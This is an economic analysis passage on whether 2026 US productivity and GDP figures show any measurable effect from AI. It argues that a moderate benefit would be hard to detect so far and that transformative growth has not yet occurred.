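American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. It was faster than the 2010s average, but businesses' recovery from the pandemic and their investment in technology other than AI could explain the difference.

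The economy as a whole grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3%, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) links part of that growth to investment in AI. This isn't evidence that AI has made businesses more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, as building a reactor did in 1975, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it.

A moderate benefit from AI would be almost impossible to see in these figures. Suppose American customers provide half of the two developers' revenue, or about $65 billion a year, and gain three dollars of extra output for each dollar they spend. The gain would be around $200 billion, or 0.6% of US GDP. If it built up over two years, it would add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which often changes by more than that from one quarter to the next for unrelated reasons. Businesses that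 are retraining staff and redesigning their work may even look less productive for a time, because the costs of co-invention come before the benefits.

The statistics rule out that AI has already been transformative. Under the milder definition of transformative AI, productivity would be growing by 6% to 10% a year, far above the actual 2.1%. The statistics are a much weaker guide to the next few years, because the models that proved the famous theorems appeared after the quarter had ended and few businesses can have reorganised around them. If AI raised productivity growth to 4% and kept it there for two years, the change would be easy to see.
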